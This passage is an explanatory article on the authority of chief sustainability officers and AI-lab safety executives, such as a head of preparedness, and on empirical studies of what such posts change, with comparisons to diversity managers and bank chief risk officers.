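# Chief sustainability officers and responsible AI executives: their authority and their effects

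## What these executives are and what counts as authority

A responsibility executive is a senior manager whose stated job is to manage a company's social, environmental or safety conduct. The most familiar kind is the chief sustainability officer (CSO), or equivalent, who is responsible for environmental and social matters. Artificial intelligence (AI) developers have added similar posts, with words like "safety", "preparedness" or "responsible AI" in the title. Outsiders usually see the title and the press release, but whether the executive can spend money, see the evidence or stop a decision depends on the company's internal rules and habits. Two executives with the same title can therefore have very different powers.

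### Two posts, twenty-one years apart

DuPont, the American chemicals maker, appointed Linda Fisher as its CSO in 2004 and was, by its own account (2016), the first publicly traded company to have one. Fisher had been deputy administrator of the US Environmental Protection Agency. According to Fisher in Weinreb Group's *CSO Back Story* (2011), DuPont's director of environment, health and safety had just retired, and the chief executive, Chad Holliday, wanted to rebuild the job around sustainability. Fisher had no background in safety, so DuPont gave that part to the vice president of engineering and found her a title to fit the rest. She called the role "very thinly staffed". In 2010 she told the magazine Site Selection that her job was to give the company strategic direction on matters such as its carbon footprint. That definition leaves unclear what happens when the head of a division prefers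 a different direction.

In December 2025 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, announced that the company was hiring a head of preparedness. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* that the job paid $555,000 a year plus equity and that Altman warned it would be stressful. According to OpenAI's advertisement, *Head of Preparedness*, the new head would lead a small team, take charge of testing the company's strongest models for severe dangers in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and make sure that the results "directly inform launch decisions". OpenAI did not mention a power to stop a launch. A writer at Quartz thought the post could be a sign that the industry was maturing, or that it was paying someone to be closer to the danger.

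Weinreb Group, which recruits CSOs and so has a stake in the standing of the post, has counted them since 2011. In September 2011 it found 29, when roughly 7,000 companies were listed in the United States. Olynec (2022) gives 95 for 2020. Weinreb Group surveyed 183 for its 2023 report, according to Trellis, a news site on sustainable business, and its *Staying the Course in an Era of Increased Regulation and Political Volatility* (2025) gives 215 at the end of 2024. The count then fell for the first time, and the firm's *The 2026 Chief Sustainability Officer Report* (2026) lists 193 on July 1, 2026, down from a slightly revised 216 for the previous edition.

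The fall in CSO numbers is probably real, though its size is uncertain. CSOs left their posts at the usual rate, about 36%, but the share who were newly appointed dropped from the usual 62% or so to 24%, which suggests that companies are leaving vacancies open. However, the firm also changed which companies it counts. For the 2025 list, a company had to meet two of three conditions (mostly traded in the US, headquartered there, CSO based there). For the 2026 list, it had to trade on one of the two big New York exchanges. The figures also track only job titles. Trellis cites Tara Hemmer's move from CSO to chief operating officer at the waste company WM as a case where the word "sustainability" may disappear from the title while the duties remain.

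### Six tests of authority

Comparing the authority of these posts requires looking beyond their titles, mainly at six things: the officer's right to make decisions, budget and staff, reporting line, access to information, protection from removal, and independence from commercial targets.

A decision right is what the rules let an officer do about a decision, and it comes in four grades. An officer who can only *advise* gives an opinion, which the person running the product may ignore. One who can *escalate* may take the matter to that person's superior, who may care just as much about the launch date. Under *joint approval*, the launch needs the signatures of both the officer and another executive, and if one refuses, a common superior has to break the deadlock. An officer with a *veto* can stop a decision, and no one at the same level or below can override them. The chief executive may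 still be able to, but must then reverse a decision the officer has already made, which is more awkward than settling a disagreement between two subordinates. In practice joint approval and a veto can be similar, and telling them apart requires knowing who breaks a deadlock.

Authority also depends on budget and staff. An officer who borrows staff from the divisions she is supposed to check will find it hard to challenge them. Surveys are an unreliable guide to these resources. In 2011 Weinreb Group reported that all the CSOs it surveyed had their own operating budget. Yet in the same publication Scott Wicker, CSO of the parcel company UPS, said that his team's money had for years come from public relations, human resources and other departments, and that he hoped for an independent budget the following year.

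A CSO's reporting line affects their access to senior leaders. In 2011, 35% of CSOs reported directly to the chief executive; by 2026, Weinreb Group put the figure at 14%. Meanwhile, the share reporting to the legal department rose from 3% to 23%, as ESG Dive noted. Weinreb Group interprets this as a sign of maturity, with chief executives setting up the function and then letting it move to where it is most useful. One could equally read it as demotion. But CSOs who report to the legal department can still have access to the chief executive. Renee Henze, CSO of the ingredients maker IFF, reports to the general counsel and told Weinreb Group that she still has regular contact with the chief executive and the board.

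An officer's access to information is easy to overlook but may matter as much as the right to make decisions. Some officers may see raw test results, while others may see only a summary written by the product division. OpenAI's head of preparedness looks to have strong access on paper, because whoever holds the job is supposed to build the tests.

OpenAI's head of preparedness has weaker protection from removal. OpenAI advertised the job as "at-will", the ordinary American arrangement under which an employer can dismiss someone at any time for almost any reason, and in 2024 it moved an earlier head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, to other work. Neither fact shows that anyone punished an inconvenient officer, but an officer whom the chief executive can replace at any time keeps a veto only as long as the chief executive allows it.

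The last test is what the officer gains when the product ships. Equity and bonuses tied to company results give her a reason to hope that the safety review goes well. Sometimes the commercial interest is part of the job. Sophia Mendelsohn, Chief Sustainability and Commercial Officer at the software company SAP, is charged with growing its sustainability software business, so she has sales to make. Her commercial role may also win her money and attention inside SAP that a purely critical officer would never get.

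### Three views of what the post does

The sceptics' theory comes from Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), which distinguishes an organization's formal structure, its offices and programs, from what its people do each day. They argued that much of this structure reflects what public opinion, the professions and the law consider proper, and that an organization gains legitimacy and resources by adding the expected offices, whether or not those offices make it work better. They named safety and pollution among the issues that lead organizations to add such offices.

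When the new office gets in the way of the work, managers keep it but loosen its connection to the rest of the organization. If they refused to have it or admitted that it was for show, they would lose the legitimacy they wanted. This gap between formal structures and daily practice is called *decoupling*. Goals stay vague, nobody collects the figures that would reveal failure, and people inside and outside the organization assume that everyone is acting in good faith. A responsibility executive in this position is a *symbolic appointment*, which signals concern to outsiders without changing what the company does.

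*Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational companies. It found that firms under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons, sometimes deliberately and sometimes unintentionally.

Meyer and Rowan's theory draws heavily on schools and hospitals, so it may apply less well to a chemicals company. They expected the organization chart to match the work closely wherever buyers can easily judge the output. Customers can judge a drum of solvent, but outsiders find it much harder to judge what the factory does to a river over thirty years, or whether an AI developer has prevented a rare disaster. So the theory may well hold for the responsibility post even in a company where it fails for the production line. Bromley and Powell (2012) also point out, in *From Smoke and Mirrors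 to Walking the Talk*, that a company can carry out its policy faithfully and still not get the intended result because it chose the wrong policy.

Research on top management gives more reason to expect these executives to have an effect. Executives act on what they notice, which depends on their background and position. Related work treats managers' attention as a scarce resource that a company allocates through its posts, meetings and reporting lines. If this is right, a named executive can change what a company notices and funds even without a veto, because putting one subject on the agenda is now somebody's job. Wicker recalled that before UPS reorganized, a few people had answered questions about sustainability ad hoc, with no one person really in charge. Kathrin Winkler, CSO of the data-storage company EMC, said that the title did not at first raise her rank but was "a big step in terms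 of visibility and access". Both were speaking to a recruiter about their own importance, so their remarks illustrate the mechanism but do not test it.

The third view is that a post created for show can acquire real influence over time. Meyer and Rowan hinted at this when they observed that people who take part in the ceremony also commit themselves to making things work backstage. Gelfand (2023), in *Chief Sustainability Officers Are in It for the Long Haul*, tells the history of the CSO in roughly this way. Most early CSOs sat in marketing and communications, and David Larcker, an accounting professor at Stanford, wondered whether they were window dressing. By 2023, three quarters of American CSOs belonged to the executive leadership team. Fisher's job at DuPont grew too. By 2011 she was in charge of government affairs and of environment, health and safety, including the part she had lacked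 at first. But more duties do not necessarily bring more power to refuse, and the falling share of CSOs who report to the chief executive suggests that their influence can also decline.

These views lead to different predictions that could be tested. If the post is decoupled, the same title should spread through companies under the same pressure while their conduct stays as varied as before. Managers should also keep evaluators at a distance, which the other two views give no reason to expect. If attention is what counts, change should come early, show first in agendas and budgets, and fade when the post falls vacant. If show turns into substance, the post should have little effect in its first years and more as it ages, even if the company created it for publicity. Comparing companies with and without such an officer will not settle the question, partly because the companies that appoint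 one may have been different to begin with.

A *concession* is a change in policy or conduct that a company makes after outsiders or employees demand it. Calling a change a concession does not imply that the demand caused it, let alone that the officer did. A change in policy counts, but if Meyer and Rowan are right, conduct may not follow, so it helps to note whether each concession changed policy or conduct. A company that creates a CSO post because campaigners asked for one has made a concession, but counting it as evidence that CSOs bring about concessions would be circular.

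### The same title at two companies

Suppose that two companies, Alder and Birch, both make electric heaters and both employ a "chief responsibility officer". (Both are invented.) On the six tests they look like this:

| Test | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Decision right | Advise | Veto over product launches |
| Budget and staff | Two people, on marketing's budget | Twenty people, own budget and laboratory |
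| Reporting line | Head of communications | Chief executive, with direct access to the board |
| Access to information | Summaries from the product division | Raw test results |
| Protection from removal | None | Only the board can dismiss |
| Independence from commercial targets | Bonus tied to sales | Fixed salary |

Each company plans to sell 400,000 units of a new heater over the winter, for a profit of $12 million. At each company, the product fails its safety review because one unit in 5,000 overheats badly enough to start a fire. Selling all the units would put 80 dangerous heaters in people's homes. A redesign would take four months, too long to sell the heater this winter.

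Alder's officer reads about "a low rate of thermal faults" in a summary. She is uneasy and writes a memo recommending delay. Her boss, who is busy with the launch campaign, passes it to the product division. The division acknowledges the memo but ships the heater in October with a new warning label, as the rules allow. Birch's officer reads the raw results and vetoes the launch. The head of products appeals to the chief executive, who could overrule the veto but knows the board would hear of it. She lets the veto stand, and Birch misses the winter sales season.

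Adding the six scores into a total would be a mistake, because a low score on one test can cancel a high score on another. If Alder's officer had a veto and nothing else changed, she would probably still ship the heater, since the summary gives her little reason to use the veto and her bonus gives her a reason not to. If Birch's chief executive could dismiss the officer at will, the officer might use the veto only once before being dismissed.

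A stopped launch is good evidence of an officer's authority only when someone powerful wanted the launch to go ahead. If Alder's chief executive happened to see the memo, was horrified, and canceled the launch herself, both heaters would stay off the market and an outsider would credit both officers equally. But Alder's officer would have no more authority than before.

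## Company data on chief sustainability officers and corporate conduct

Companies seldom publish what powers their CSOs have, so researchers who compare hundreds of companies usually cannot tell whether a CSO holds a veto or only writes memos. They can see whether a company has a CSO and how a rating agency or regulator records its conduct. Most statistical studies therefore compare companies that have a CSO, whether strong or weak, with companies that have none. If half of all CSOs had the powers of Birch's officer and changed a great deal, and the other half were in the position of Alder's and changed nothing, the average effect would be half the first group's effect.

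### Ratings with and without a CSO

Fu, Tang and Chen (2020), in *Chief sustainability officers and corporate social (Ir)responsibility*, followed large American companies in the S&P 500 from 2005 to 2014. They scored responsible and irresponsible activity separately, since a company can pay for a school and pollute a river in the same year. The scores covered community, diversity, employee relations, the environment and products. Companies with a CSO had more responsible activity and less irresponsible activity. Chen later reported in INSEAD Knowledge's *How to Make the Most of a Chief Sustainability Officer* that, across 442 companies, those with a CSO scored 1.342 units higher on responsible activity and 3.338 units lower on irresponsible activity. These units have no obvious meaning outside their scales, so it is hard to tell whether the differences are large. The second difference is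 about two and a half times the first, but that comparison assumes that the two scales are comparable.

Fu and colleagues had predicted the lopsided result. They reasoned that a CSO would draw attention mostly to bad news about social matters, because executives, like the public, react more strongly to a scandal than to a good deed. A company earns some goodwill with generous sick leave but much more blame if it sells an unsafe product. The data fit this explanation, but they would also fit one in which the CSO is simply good at answering a rating agency's complaints.

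Peters, Romi and Sanchez (2019) found much less favourable results in *The Influence of Corporate Sustainability Officers on Performance*. They studied how companies' sustainability ratings changed after they first appointed a CSO, using 419 companies and 79 appointments between 2002 and 2008. On average, they found no improvement and concluded that the post may be more symbolic than substantive. Companies that already had relatively good ratings did improve, but only after three years, while companies with poor ratings did not.

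Peters and his co-authors also separated officers who had worked on sustainability before from those who had not. In companies with poor ratings, performance did not improve after an expert was appointed, and it initially declined after a non-expert was appointed. In companies with good ratings, performance improved after the appointment of an expert, but only after four years. Well-rated companies that hired a non-expert also improved in the long run, which makes it harder to credit the improvement to expertise. The researchers suggest that these companies could rely on the staff and habits they already had. The groups were also small. If the 79 appointments were split evenly by expertise and earlier rating, each of the four groups would have about twenty.

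The two studies may be compatible. If a CSO needs three or four years to have an effect, a sample that runs to 2014 will include more officers who have had that time than one that ends in 2008. The delay would also fit the view that a post created for show can gain substance later, but the delayed effect appeared only at companies that were already doing fairly well. Nobody has tested whether the later years explain the difference between the studies.

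Studies may also disagree because researchers count different people as CSOs. According to INSEAD Knowledge, 90 companies in the S&P 500 had a CSO in 2014. Hatsios's 2023 undergraduate thesis, *Chief Sustainability Officers*, puts Weinreb Group's count for that year at 36. For *Compensation Incentives and the Effect of Chief Sustainability Officers*, Black, Ding and colleagues (2024) searched job titles for words about the environment, social matters and sustainability, so they include posts such as senior vice president for environment, health and safety. They found a CSO at 11% of companies in the broader S&P 1500 index in 2007 and at 39% in 2022. Such a wide definition includes safety managers whose jobs may have existed for decades under other titles. If a narrower definition excludes these managers, their work makes the comparison group of companies "without a CSO" look better.

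More recent studies of ratings also disagree. Jasa, Le and Nie (2025), in *Chief Sustainability Officer's Impact on Environmental, Social, and Governance Performance Measures*, found that companies with a CSO had higher ratings on all three parts of ESG (environmental, social and governance performance), the usual headings under which agencies rate companies for investors. Their total rating rose in the year they appointed the CSO. Hatsios compared 500 large companies, 291 of which had a CSO or an equivalent, and found no significant difference between those with and without one in ESG ratings from MSCI, a company that sells ratings and stock indexes.

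### What a good score measures

A rise in the first year is surprising if the rating reflects what factories do, because a new CSO can publish a policy within months, but replacing a boiler or a supplier usually takes longer. It is less surprising if the rating partly reflects policies, targets and published reports, since the company could then gain points from the paperwork that comes with the new post, or from the post itself. Peters and his co-authors raise this possibility about the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a list of companies selected for their sustainability. Earlier research had found that companies with a CSO were more likely to be on the list, and Peters and his co-authors inferred that the people who run the index treat having one as a sign of capability.

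Most agencies do not publish every detail of their scoring, but a Korean study shows how the problem can arise. *The Impact of Chief Sustainability Officers on Environmental Performance* (Ebele, Bae and Kim, 2023) covers 71 large listed companies from 2017 to 2020, a total of 284 observations. The researchers read each company's sustainability report and gave the company a point for each item it met on a ten-item list of environmental performance. The items they print include setting a target for greenhouse gas emissions, committing to energy efficiency, having a research and investment plan, and taking part in sustainability reporting. None of these requires measuring what the company emitted, so a company could score highly in a year when its emissions rose.

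Ebele and colleagues scored the CSO in the same way, with points for having a sustainability team, a designated leader, and a role for the team in strategy and risk management. Each extra point was associated with a 0.069-point higher environmental performance score. A company with all six items would score about 0.4 points higher out of ten than a company with none. The p-value was 0.085, meaning that if there were no relationship, chance would produce one at least this strong about 8.5% of the time. They call the result significant, but many researchers want a p-value below 0.05.

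When the researchers added a third score, for general sustainability practices such as charity work, training and workplace safety, the CSO coefficient fell to 0.047 and was no longer significant by any usual standard. They conclude that CSOs improve environmental performance entirely through these practices. This is possible, but all three scores come from the same reports, and a company that writes long, detailed reports will tend to score well on all of them, with or without an influential CSO. The number of directors on the board predicted environmental performance far more reliably than the CSO score did, but that doesn't show that enlarging a board would reduce pollution.

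A difference in targets is similarly weak evidence of a difference in emissions. In Hatsios's sample, 89% of companies with a CSO had set a target for cutting carbon emissions, compared with 69% of the others. Setting a target is a change in policy, and sometimes one that campaigners have asked for, but large cuts may not follow quickly. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) compared companies that had promised to reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by the middle of the century with similar companies that had not, before and after the promise, and found little evidence of large or immediate cuts. Such promises run for decades, so the absence of early cuts does not prove that they will fail.

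One of the largest studies, *Chief Sustainability Officer (CSO) power and sustainability-based compensation for climate change disclosure* (Toukabri, 2024), examines disclosure in 18,834 company-years (one company observed for one year) from 33 countries between 2011 and 2021. Companies with a CSO in top management disclosed more about climate change. Emissions intensity, the amount of carbon released relative to the size of the business, fell gradually across the sample, but this does not show that CSOs caused the fall. Better disclosure has some value because outsiders can use it to press the company, but a CSO could produce a great deal of it without changing anything else.

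### Toxic releases and carbon

Pollution data are a harder test of a chief sustainability officer's effect, because appointing one does not in itself change the figures. In the United States, many industrial sites must report their toxic releases to the Environmental Protection Agency every year. The companies compile the figures themselves, so the data are not independent measurements.

Kanashiro and Rivera (2019), cited by Black and colleagues in their review of earlier work, studied the S&P 500 companies that had to report toxic releases between 2006 and 2011. They expected companies with a chief sustainability officer (CSO) to pollute less, but found that these companies polluted more, even when matched with similar companies that had no CSO. Among companies under strict environmental regulation, however, those with a CSO polluted less.

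*An Empirical Evaluation*, a seminar abstract from Warwick Business School, reports nearly the opposite, that appointing a CSO can cut a company's toxic releases by 20%. It compares changes from 2000 to 2020 at American manufacturing facilities whose owner appointed a CSO with changes at those whose owner did not. The reduction was particularly large in underserved communities, which tend to have more of the dirtiest plants nearby. Facilities also did more to reduce pollution at its source, for example by using less of a toxic chemical. This gives the result a plausible mechanism, which most of the rating studies lack.

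The findings may conflict because heavily polluting companies are under more pressure to appoint a CSO. Comparing pollution levels, rather than changes in pollution, would then make CSOs look harmful. This cannot fully explain the conflict, because Kanashiro and Rivera got similar results when they used the change in emissions as their outcome. The studies also cover different periods, and CSOs appointed after 2011 may have been more effective. If the 20% figure is right, it is stronger evidence that the post works than any of the ratings. But it comes from a short abstract that gives no margin of error, so it would be premature to dismiss a published study that found the opposite.

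Researchers using carbon data must also choose between total emissions and intensity, which is emissions relative to sales. Suppose a company's sales grow from $100 million to $120 million while its emissions grow from 100,000 tonnes to 110,000. Its CSO can report progress because intensity has fallen by about 8%, even though total emissions have risen by 10%. Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues studied the American program that has required large emitters to report greenhouse gases since 2010. They found that affected companies reduced their intensity more than other companies did, but not their total emissions. Researchers studying CSOs could easily find a favourable effect or none, depending on which measure they used.

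### Selection

Chen tells managers that appointing a CSO can improve a company's sustainability performance. The comparison supports this advice only if companies with and without a CSO would otherwise have behaved alike. But companies that appoint a CSO clearly already differ from those that do not, a problem known as *selection*. In *When Should Sustainability Have A C‐Suite Seat?*, Liu (2025) argues from a sample of S&P 500 companies that outside pressures and internal features together lead companies to create the post. Hatsios found a CSO or equivalent at more than 70% of large companies in chemicals and transportation, but at fewer than half of those in healthcare and retailing.

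An invented example shows how much this can matter. The average rating of companies that appoint a CSO rises from 50 to 58 on a 100-point scale over the next few years. The average for similar companies that don't appoint one also rises, from 50 to 55, perhaps because regulation has become stricter or the rating agency more generous. The average for all companies without a CSO, including many with low ratings, rises from 40 to 44.

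| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that appoint a CSO | 50 | 58 | +8 |
| Similar companies without one | 50 | 55 | +5 |
| All companies without one | 40 | 44 | +4 |

Companies that appointed a CSO gained 8 points, while similar companies without one gained 5. The difference of 3 points is a better estimate of the CSO's effect than the 8-point gain alone or the 14-point gap between the final ratings of 58 and 44. Economists call this subtraction of one group's change from the other's *difference-in-differences*. Dietz and Hastreiter used it to study net-zero promises, and the Warwick study used it for toxic releases.

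To find the "similar companies", researchers often use propensity score matching. They first estimate how likely each company is to have a CSO, given characteristics such as its size, industry, profits and earlier rating. Then they pair each company that has a CSO with one that doesn't but was about equally likely to have one. Entropy balancing keeps more of the companies and gives them different weights. If companies with a CSO have average assets of $30 billion, and the only two without one have $10 billion and $40 billion, giving the larger company twice the weight of the smaller makes their weighted average $30 billion too. In practice, researchers do this for many characteristics at once.

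These methods remove only the differences that researchers have measured. When Jasa and colleagues used both methods, companies with a CSO still had higher ratings, so differences in the characteristics they balanced probably do not explain the gap. But databases rarely record a chief executive's convictions or a plan to close the dirtiest plant. Difference-in-differences also accounts for hidden differences that stay constant, such as a founder's lasting influence, because they affect the rating equally before and after the appointment. It fails when something else changes at about the same time as the appointment.

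In the example, suppose the companies that appointed a CSO had also just hired chief executives who cared about the environment, and who would have raised the rating by 2 points on their own. Suppose also that the agency gives 1 point for having a named executive in charge of sustainability. Then none of the 3 points credited to the CSO would come from the CSO's work, even though the researchers had matched the companies perfectly on everything they could observe.

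Selection can also make a CSO look less effective than she is. A company that expects its pollution to rise because it is opening new plants may hire a CSO to deal with the consequences. The bias is upward when a company appoints a CSO after an unusually bad year and its rating recovers mostly because the next year is more normal. Peters and his co-authors controlled for earlier performance and for factors that might lead a company to create the post, which reduces these biases but cannot rule them out.

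Better evidence would come from companies that gained or lost a CSO for reasons unrelated to their conduct, such as an officer's sudden illness. The unfilled posts behind the recent fall in Weinreb Group's count might also help, if researchers could separate companies that failed to find a replacement from those that had lost interest in sustainability.

### Financial results

A CSO who makes money for the company will probably find it easier to keep her budget, so studies of financial performance offer indirect evidence about her authority. In *How does Sustainability Leadership Affect Firm Performance?*, Wiengarten, Lo and Lam (2017) examined listed American companies that had appointed a chief officer of corporate social responsibility, an older name for much the same job. They found financial benefits only under certain conditions, and the benefits were largest when the appointee was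 a woman with a background in the field. This result is hard to interpret because companies that choose such a person may take the job more seriously in other ways, and comparing more subgroups makes it more likely that one will do well by chance.

Chen reports that a year after appointing a CSO, companies had a higher Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the replacement cost of its assets. Investors may have expected the CSO to bring in customers or prevent lawsuits. But successful companies can more easily afford another executive, and the market may have been responding to their success instead.

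Black and colleagues report that Arora and others (2020) found investors reacted little when a CSO joined a company's five best-paid executives, though more favourably if the company had known sustainability problems. In their own draft, Black and colleagues compare companies whose CSO was among the five best paid with companies whose CSO earned less. Because every company in the comparison has a CSO, the results can't be explained by differences between companies that appoint one and companies that don't, but they could still reflect other differences between companies that pay their CSO well and those that pay less. A CSO was among the five best paid in 375 of the 5,562 company-years. These companies did better on sustainability, notably with fewer new controversies, but worse financially.

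The financial losses were concentrated at companies where the chief executive or chief financial officer also held the CSO title. Those companies did not do better on sustainability either. This is one of the few results that bear directly on the design of the post, and it suggests that adding the title to an existing top job achieves little. But companies that were already struggling may be more likely to combine the jobs, which could also explain the weak results.

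### Conditions that recur

Expertise has the widest support of all the conditions that might make a CSO more effective. It matters in Peters and his co-authors' ratings, in Wiengarten and colleagues' financial results and in Hatsios's data on carbon targets, although these outcomes are so different that the agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Expertise may also indicate how serious the company was, because a company that hires an outside specialist has probably already decided to do something. Hatsios found the most relevant experience among officers hired from outside to work only as CSO, and the least among insiders who combined the post with another job.

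The evidence on board committees is thinner, even though it comes from the most favourable study. Fu and colleagues state in their abstract that a CSO affects both good and bad conduct more when the board has a sustainability committee. In a later article, Chen partly contradicts this, reporting that CSOs reduced irresponsible activity more when there was a committee but increased responsible activity less. Chen suggests that the committee and the CSO may disagree about what counts as doing good, or compete for money and support, while both want to avoid scandals. Ebele and colleagues also review earlier studies, which had mixed results on whether sustainability committees and teams improve performance. Adding a committee therefore may not strengthen a company's CSO in every respect.

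The evidence that outside pressure matters is more convincing, because it appears in both ratings and pollution data. In Fu and colleagues' sample, having a CSO was associated with a larger fall in irresponsible activity in "culpable" industries such as tobacco, although Chen found no such pattern for responsible activity. In Kanashiro and Rivera's sample, having a CSO was associated with less pollution where regulation was strict and more where it was not. Kanashiro and Rivera argue that enforcement makes pollution easier to monitor and gives someone a reason to answer for it. A CSO who can warn a plant manager that the regulator will fine the company also doesn't have to rely on her rank to make her case.

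A commentary in Fortune (2023) offers some evidence against relying on regulation to strengthen the post. It complained that new disclosure rules were forcing CSOs to concentrate on accounting and compliance instead of planning reductions. But those rules were about reporting, while Kanashiro and Rivera wrote about strict environmental regulation. A duty to publish figures may take up a CSO's time without giving her much leverage.

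Fewer studies examine how companies pay their CSOs, but this topic is the most closely connected to the tests of authority. Black and colleagues found that, among well-paid officers, those who received more of their pay as salary were the most effective at improving sustainability performance. Yet equity made up 71% of the average officer's pay in this group, which could discourage her from pursuing improvements that are expensive this year and pay off in ten years, if at all.

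## Comparable officers in banking, employment, privacy and medicines

Studies of CSOs seldom record what the officer may decide, but researchers and legislators have documented a few comparable posts in more detail. American employers must report the makeup of their workforce to the government every year, so researchers can see what changed after a company appointed a diversity manager. Listed banks disclose the rank of their chief risk officer and, if the rank is high enough, the officer's pay. European law sets out the powers of the people who check a company's medicines and its use of personal data. Researchers can use these posts to learn which of the six tests of authority matter, at least for the decisions such officers usually make.

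### Diversity managers and committees

*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) compared seven programs that employers use to bring more women and Black employees into management. Three made a person or group responsible for the result: affirmative action plans, which are written plans with yearly goals; committees drawn from different departments; and full-time diversity staff. Two tried to change how managers behave, by training them or by evaluating them on diversity. The other two offered mentors and networks to the employees.

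The researchers used federal workforce reports from 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 and asked human resources managers when each program had started and stopped. They compared each workplace before and after it adopted a program, adjusting for national trends and changes in its size, lawsuits and local labor market. For five of the programs, the table gives each group's average share of managers in the year of adoption, followed by the estimated share with the program in place.

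| Program | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | 23.0% → 26.2% | 1.4% → 1.8% | 2.0% → 2.2% |
| Full-time diversity staff | 15.7% → 17.1% | 1.4% → 1.6% | 2.1% → 2.4% |
| Affirmative action plan | 13.2% → 14.2% | 1.7% → 1.7% | 2.4% → 2.5% |
| Diversity training | 19.4% → 19.4% | 1.7% → 1.6% | 2.2% → 2.3% |
| Diversity evaluations | 16.0% → 16.8% | 1.7% → 1.7% | 2.4% → 2.2% |

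Only committees and full-time staff brought statistically significant gains for all three groups. The one significant change after training was a fall in Black women's share of management, and Black men's share fell after evaluations. Even the best programs had modest effects. Full-time staff raised Black men's share by 14%, which was only 0.3 percentage points. Training and evaluations did more for white women in workplaces that also had a plan, a committee or diversity staff, which suggests that somebody has to follow up on what managers learn.

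Committees did at least as well as full-time staff for women, although they require no new employees. Kalev and colleagues suggest that a committee may work because it makes people from several departments responsible for the goal. The committees' performance is some evidence that budget and staff are not the main source of an officer's influence, though the researchers did not record how much money or help the committees had. They also did not record whether a diversity manager could block a promotion or only comment on it. The results therefore fit the view that a named person can change what a company pays attention to without a veto, but they do not show how much a veto would have added.

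Federal contractors are legally required to put someone in charge of their affirmative action program, and that person must have "the authority, resources, support of and access to top management" to carry it out. Becoming a contractor, and so taking on this duty, did not by itself make management more diverse, but a federal compliance review did. After a review, the odds that a manager was a white woman (the share who were, divided by the share who were not) rose by about 8%, and the odds for Black men rose by about as much. Only a third of the contractors ever had a review. This fits Kanashiro and Rivera's finding that companies with a CSO polluted less where regulation was strict. In both cases, the officers seem to benefit from having an enforcer outside the company.

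To test for selection, Kalev and her co-authors checked whether diversity had already begun to change two or three years before a program started, and repeated the analysis using only workplaces that adopted the program at some point. Their results held up, but a change in the employer's attitude in the same year as the appointment could still explain some of the effect.

*The Impact of Chief Diversity Officers on Diverse Faculty Hiring* (Bradley, Garven and colleagues, 2018) found no significant increase in the hiring of professors from underrepresented groups after American research universities appointed an executive-level diversity officer. This may be because academic departments choose most new professors, which would leave the officer little say in hiring despite the high rank.

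### Chief risk officers at banks

A chief risk officer (CRO) oversees risk across a bank's businesses. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured the CRO's standing at 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. Their index combines six facts, mostly from public filings. Four concern the officer: whether the bank has a CRO, whether the CRO is an executive officer, whether the CRO is among the five best-paid executives, and how the CRO's pay compares with the chief executive's. Two concern the board: whether any independent director on its risk committee has worked in finance, and whether the committee meets more often than the sample average. A statistical procedure weights the six facts by how they vary together, so the researchers did not have to choose the weights themselves.

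The index does not measure decision rights. Pay is an incomplete proxy for power because companies must disclose the pay of only their five best-paid executives. For a CRO outside that group, the researchers assumed a figure just below the fifth-highest. They defined *tail risk* as the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about twelve days. Tail risk averaged 4.7%.

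Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and lower tail risk during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, a one-standard-deviation increase in the index was associated with 5% to 13% lower tail risk, depending on the method. With that reduction, a typical bank would lose between 4.1% and 4.4% on one of its worst days instead of 4.7%, which is useful but hardly enough to save a bank that is about to fail.

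Having a CRO explains little about why some banks lost far more than others in 2008, because all of the banks had one by then, up from 40% in 1994. Ellul and Yerramilli also tried to separate the officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's oversight. In the crisis years, higher relative pay was associated mainly with higher profits, while better board oversight was associated with fewer bad loans, lower tail risk and higher share returns. When they compared each bank with itself over the longer period, neither measure alone was significantly related to tail risk. An influential officer and an attentive board may each need the other to reduce that risk, or the measures may be too crude to separate their effects.

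A cautious bank may also choose both safer investments and a stronger CRO. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this. Banks with high tail risk in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management in later years, and did not strengthen it more than other banks. To get closer to cause and effect, the researchers predicted each bank's index from the changes that other banks of similar size had made between 1998 and 2000. They reasoned that a bank's own appetite for risk cannot explain what its peers did. The index was still linked to tail risk. But banks of similar size may have faced the same regulators and markets, which could have affected their risk in other ways. The researchers concede that it is very difficult to separate the effect of risk management from the effect of a bank's own caution.

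Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) give more direct evidence that reporting lines matter, in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. They collected data on 372 American banks for 2006 and followed their results from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer (CRO) reported to the board of directors had better share returns and return on equity than other banks, while those whose CRO reported to the chief executive did worse. Most of their other measures of risk management had no clear relationship with performance. Aebi and colleagues think that the two executives' interests conflict, since a chief executive gains from growth in good years, when a strong CRO may seem to hold back profits. A CRO who reports to the chief executive would have to keep the job through those years to help in a crash. However, boards that ask to hear from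 the CRO directly may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain some of the difference in performance.

The most serious challenge comes from *The Hazards of Expert Control*, by Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Dobbin (2017). They studied 157 large banks from 1995 to 2010 and argue that chief risk officers (CROs) encouraged the growth of new, complex derivatives. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a loan or an interest rate. In their account, CROs aimed for the highest return at a given level of risk, and derivatives let them take the bank up to its limits. Pernell told the American Sociological Association that CROs came to believe a margin for error "didn't serve shareholders". Other managers may also have become less careful once someone else was in charge of risk.

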